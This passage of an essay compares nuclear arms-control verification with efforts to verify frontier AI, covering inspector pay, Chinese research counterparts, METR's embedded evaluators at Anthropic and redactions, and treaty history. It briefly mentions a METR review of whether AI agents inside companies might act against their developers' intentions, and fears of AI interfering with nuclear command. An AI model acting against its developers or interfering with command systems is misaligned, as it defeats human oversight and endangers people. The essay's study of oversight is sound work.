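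This account convincingly explains how negotiations can fail, but nuclear negotiators often overcame the problem. In 1972 the Soviet Union refused inspections and both sides relied on satellites. By 1991 they had agreed to let inspectors into bases for long-range missiles. Baker attributes this partly to governments learning from limited inspections that the risks were tolerable. In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970, although the agency was judging its own record.

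Nuclear inspectors have also dealt with commercial secrets. Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules, and the main uranium producers opposed inspections of mines. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection.

AI companies have more to lose from a leak than nuclear programs do. A rival that stole a centrifuge design would still have to build thousands of centrifuges, but it could run a stolen AI model immediately on chips it already had. However, a government can legally require a company to admit inspectors, which nobody could do to the Pentagon or the Soviet Navy. AI should therefore be easier to inspect than nuclear weapons within one country, even if it is harder to inspect between rival countries.

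### Pay, careers and start-ups

AI engineers have many possible employers, whereas arms control physicists had so few that MacArthur paid universities to create posts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Governments could afford to compete at the lower end of that range. The international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban has about 100 inspectors. An AI inspectorate of the same size would cost, in salaries:

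100 × $500,000 = $50 million a year

This is a third of what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. Donors would find it much harder, since the entire 2024 FlexHEG round, about $4.1 million, would pay eight such engineers for a year.

Because the job market is strong, engineers can return to industry after a year or two. They should therefore be easier for donors to attract than physicists were for MacArthur, but harder to keep. Frank von Hippel worked on plutonium for half a century. Few engineers are likely to turn down AI salaries for that long, and those who plan to return to industry have some reason not to offend a future employer.

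The recipients also differ. SGS, UCS and FAS are university or nonprofit groups, while about three-quarters of the FlexHEG money went to start-ups. Start-ups can build devices in quantity but are less suited to persuading a foreign government that the devices are safe. The Princeton physicists published their method for checking warheads, so scientists at Sandia could show how it might leak secrets. A Chinese official would want at least as much scrutiny of an American company's network tap.

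Daley recommends that testers of verification equipment disclose their funding, let others repeat the tests and publish the range of error. They could keep some attack methods secret so that the results don't help people cheat. Donors could add these terms to a company's grant at little extra cost.

### The time available

The procedures chemical weapons inspectors have used since 1997 still mostly work because the weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that AI inspectors will have to revise theirs constantly, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

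Nuclear scientists often had much more time for technical work than AI researchers may have. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a complete nuclear test ban before governments included them in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

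Privately funded projects can move fast. NRDC had a seismic station running in Kazakhstan within six weeks. And much of what AI inspectors would examine, such as buildings, cables and power supplies, changes more slowly than the models do.

Getting legal approval may cause worse delays than engineering. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some new technology by a majority vote, but wider inspection powers needed each country's approval. Getting those approvals took years, and many countries still have not given theirs. An AI agreement that let a technical body update the methods and the limit on computing would therefore last longer than one that fixed both in the text.

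### Scientists in China

In the 1980s, American physicists could work with Evgeny Velikhov, who could take a proposal to Gorbachev. AI researchers have no obvious equivalent. Participants at the Berkeley workshop reported finding almost nobody in mainland China who worked on verifying an AI treaty. They may have overlooked people who publish only in Chinese, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes technical safety research on the most advanced AI as newer in China than in the United States.

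The best evidence of a counterpart community is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which twelve Western and Chinese authors published in November for the Safe AI Forum, an American group. They argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust.

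The paper is cautious about how soon any of this could happen. It says that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. FAS and the Committee of Soviet Scientists were at roughly this stage when they began their joint study of warhead detection, before anyone had offered them a warship. Scholars can write a paper together without access to a data centre, but running an experiment in one would require the cooperation of its owner and probably the government.

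Most other contacts have been among policy specialists. In March 2026, Safe AI Forum researchers met scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, covers cooperation on safety, military uses and disinformation. One contributor, Lu Chuanying, is also an author of the Safe AI Forum paper.

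In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI. They were concerned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The group's work helps inform official talks, so it has some of the access to government that Velikhov had. But Velikhov was also a physicist who could get instruments installed in the ground.

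China does have institutions with that kind of scientific standing. In early 2025, researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a national network for research on AI development and safety. It appears to be the body that Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the China AI Safety and Development Association in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They consider its creation a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of advanced AI, though the network covers a much broader subject than verification.

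Chinese experts also follow foreign research closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a report that cites technical work from Germany. The report's four authors have ties to bodies including the industry and public security ministries. Like Velikhov, whose project needed the Central Committee's approval, they are hardly independent of the state. But an American engineer looking for a partner in China needs someone who can get permission for an experiment, and ties to a ministry might help.

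### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside physicists could often work without official data. The Union of Concerned Scientists panel of 1984 used published physics, and its critic Robert Jastrow checked one of its numbers with a map and a pin. Outsiders can't calculate how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic in this way, so someone has to examine that research from inside the company.

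In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or has commercial value. The evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

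According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

The table compares these terms with those of the outside physicists, JASON and the nuclear inspectors whom Baker describes:

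| Analysts | What they can see | Who can restrict what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| SGS, UCS and FAS | Public records, satellite images and their own measurements | No government or company |
| JASON | Classified government data | The government, which keeps most of it secret |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal AI tools and unpublished information | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
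| IAEA inspectors | Nuclear sites that governments have declared, and sometimes other places | The IAEA, which keeps inspection data confidential |

METR's first reports after the October announcement show how much the redactions matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

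An earlier exercise had gone more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. It found that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is closer to a trade secret than the behavior of its agents, and it is also what governments would most need to know if they agreed to slow AI development.

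Readers cannot check METR's reasoning about the redacted evidence. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it, so a second opinion would have been particularly useful.

METR's position is closer to the IAEA's than to SGS's. Like METR, the IAEA keeps what it sees confidential and publishes general conclusions. It can report that it cannot confirm a country's compliance, even without proof of a violation. METR can similarly warn readers that a conclusion depends on something Anthropic has removed. But unlike the IAEA, whose rights come from international agreements, METR gets its rights from Anthropic.

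In September, before the new arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

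METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This partly answers the charge about independence. The charge about authority still stands because Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas UCS needed nobody's permission to criticise the Atomic Energy Commission.

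### Whether ready tools bring agreements about

Companies that build verification tools, such as Amodo, argue that such tools made nuclear agreements possible. The general reason, according to Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), is that holding back is rational for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival is also constrained. Verification can give that confidence to governments that do not trust each other.

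The history of treaties suggests that governments often leave out verification for reasons other than doubt that it would work. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Satellites and sensors did not get worse in the 2000s, so governments must have had other reasons for not including it.

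These results come from a two-day event, and a simple count gives a minor nineteenth-century agreement the same weight as New START. The explanation is weaker than the numbers. Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. But under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, because neither government trusted the other. Wan and colleagues later give a better explanation, that the most durable systems arose where adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating.

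The CTBT is the clearest case of verification tools being ready before enough governments were willing to commit. Its monitoring network works, but the treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. New START had working inspections for years and still expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Leaders have also made agreements without any inspections, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991 over nuclear weapons on ships.

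Working equipment may not be enough to give people confidence in verification, even between allies. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain sponsored an exercise in which participants practised verifying the dismantlement of a warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt.

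Verification tools mainly help governments that already want an agreement. In 1963 both sides wanted some kind of test ban, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Better instruments might have narrowed the gap between the three annual inspections the Soviet Union offered and the seven the United States wanted. Opponents of a ban would still have argued that the Soviet Union could muffle its tests in large caverns.

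Such opportunities can be short, which is a good reason to prepare for them. The Soviet test moratorium was about a year old when NRDC's first station went up, and it lasted only seven more months. IFP makes this case by describing work on verification as creating "option value" for cooperation, and it recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Those talks are at an early stage. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) explains that the dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents, both agreed in September 2026, include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a much stricter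 agreement that would halt dangerous AI development. They think that the agreement would be technically sufficient today but that the political will for it does not exist.

Daley gives one reason such will may be harder to find for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits partly because neither could escape retaliation, so a few hundred extra missiles would not have won a war. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has much more to gain from refusing limits, and better monitoring would not change that. The argument is weaker if leads prove temporary or if rival governments fear losing control of their own AI systems.

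Governments may start with the narrower subject of AI in nuclear forces. Perry World House thinks cooperation could be easier there than on AI or nuclear weapons separately. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Compute verification could do little to check such a promise, since the software in a command system might need very few chips.

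Another contribution from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) finds that arms control oversight often, but not always, gets stricter as weapons become more dangerous. It suggests that governments could regulate AI models according to their capabilities, but that the most feasible first step would be reporting and monitoring requirements rather than intrusive inspections. The IAEA and the two superpowers also started with limited checks. Donors who want technology to verify a full treaty may therefore have to fund years of work on devices that the first agreements do not use.
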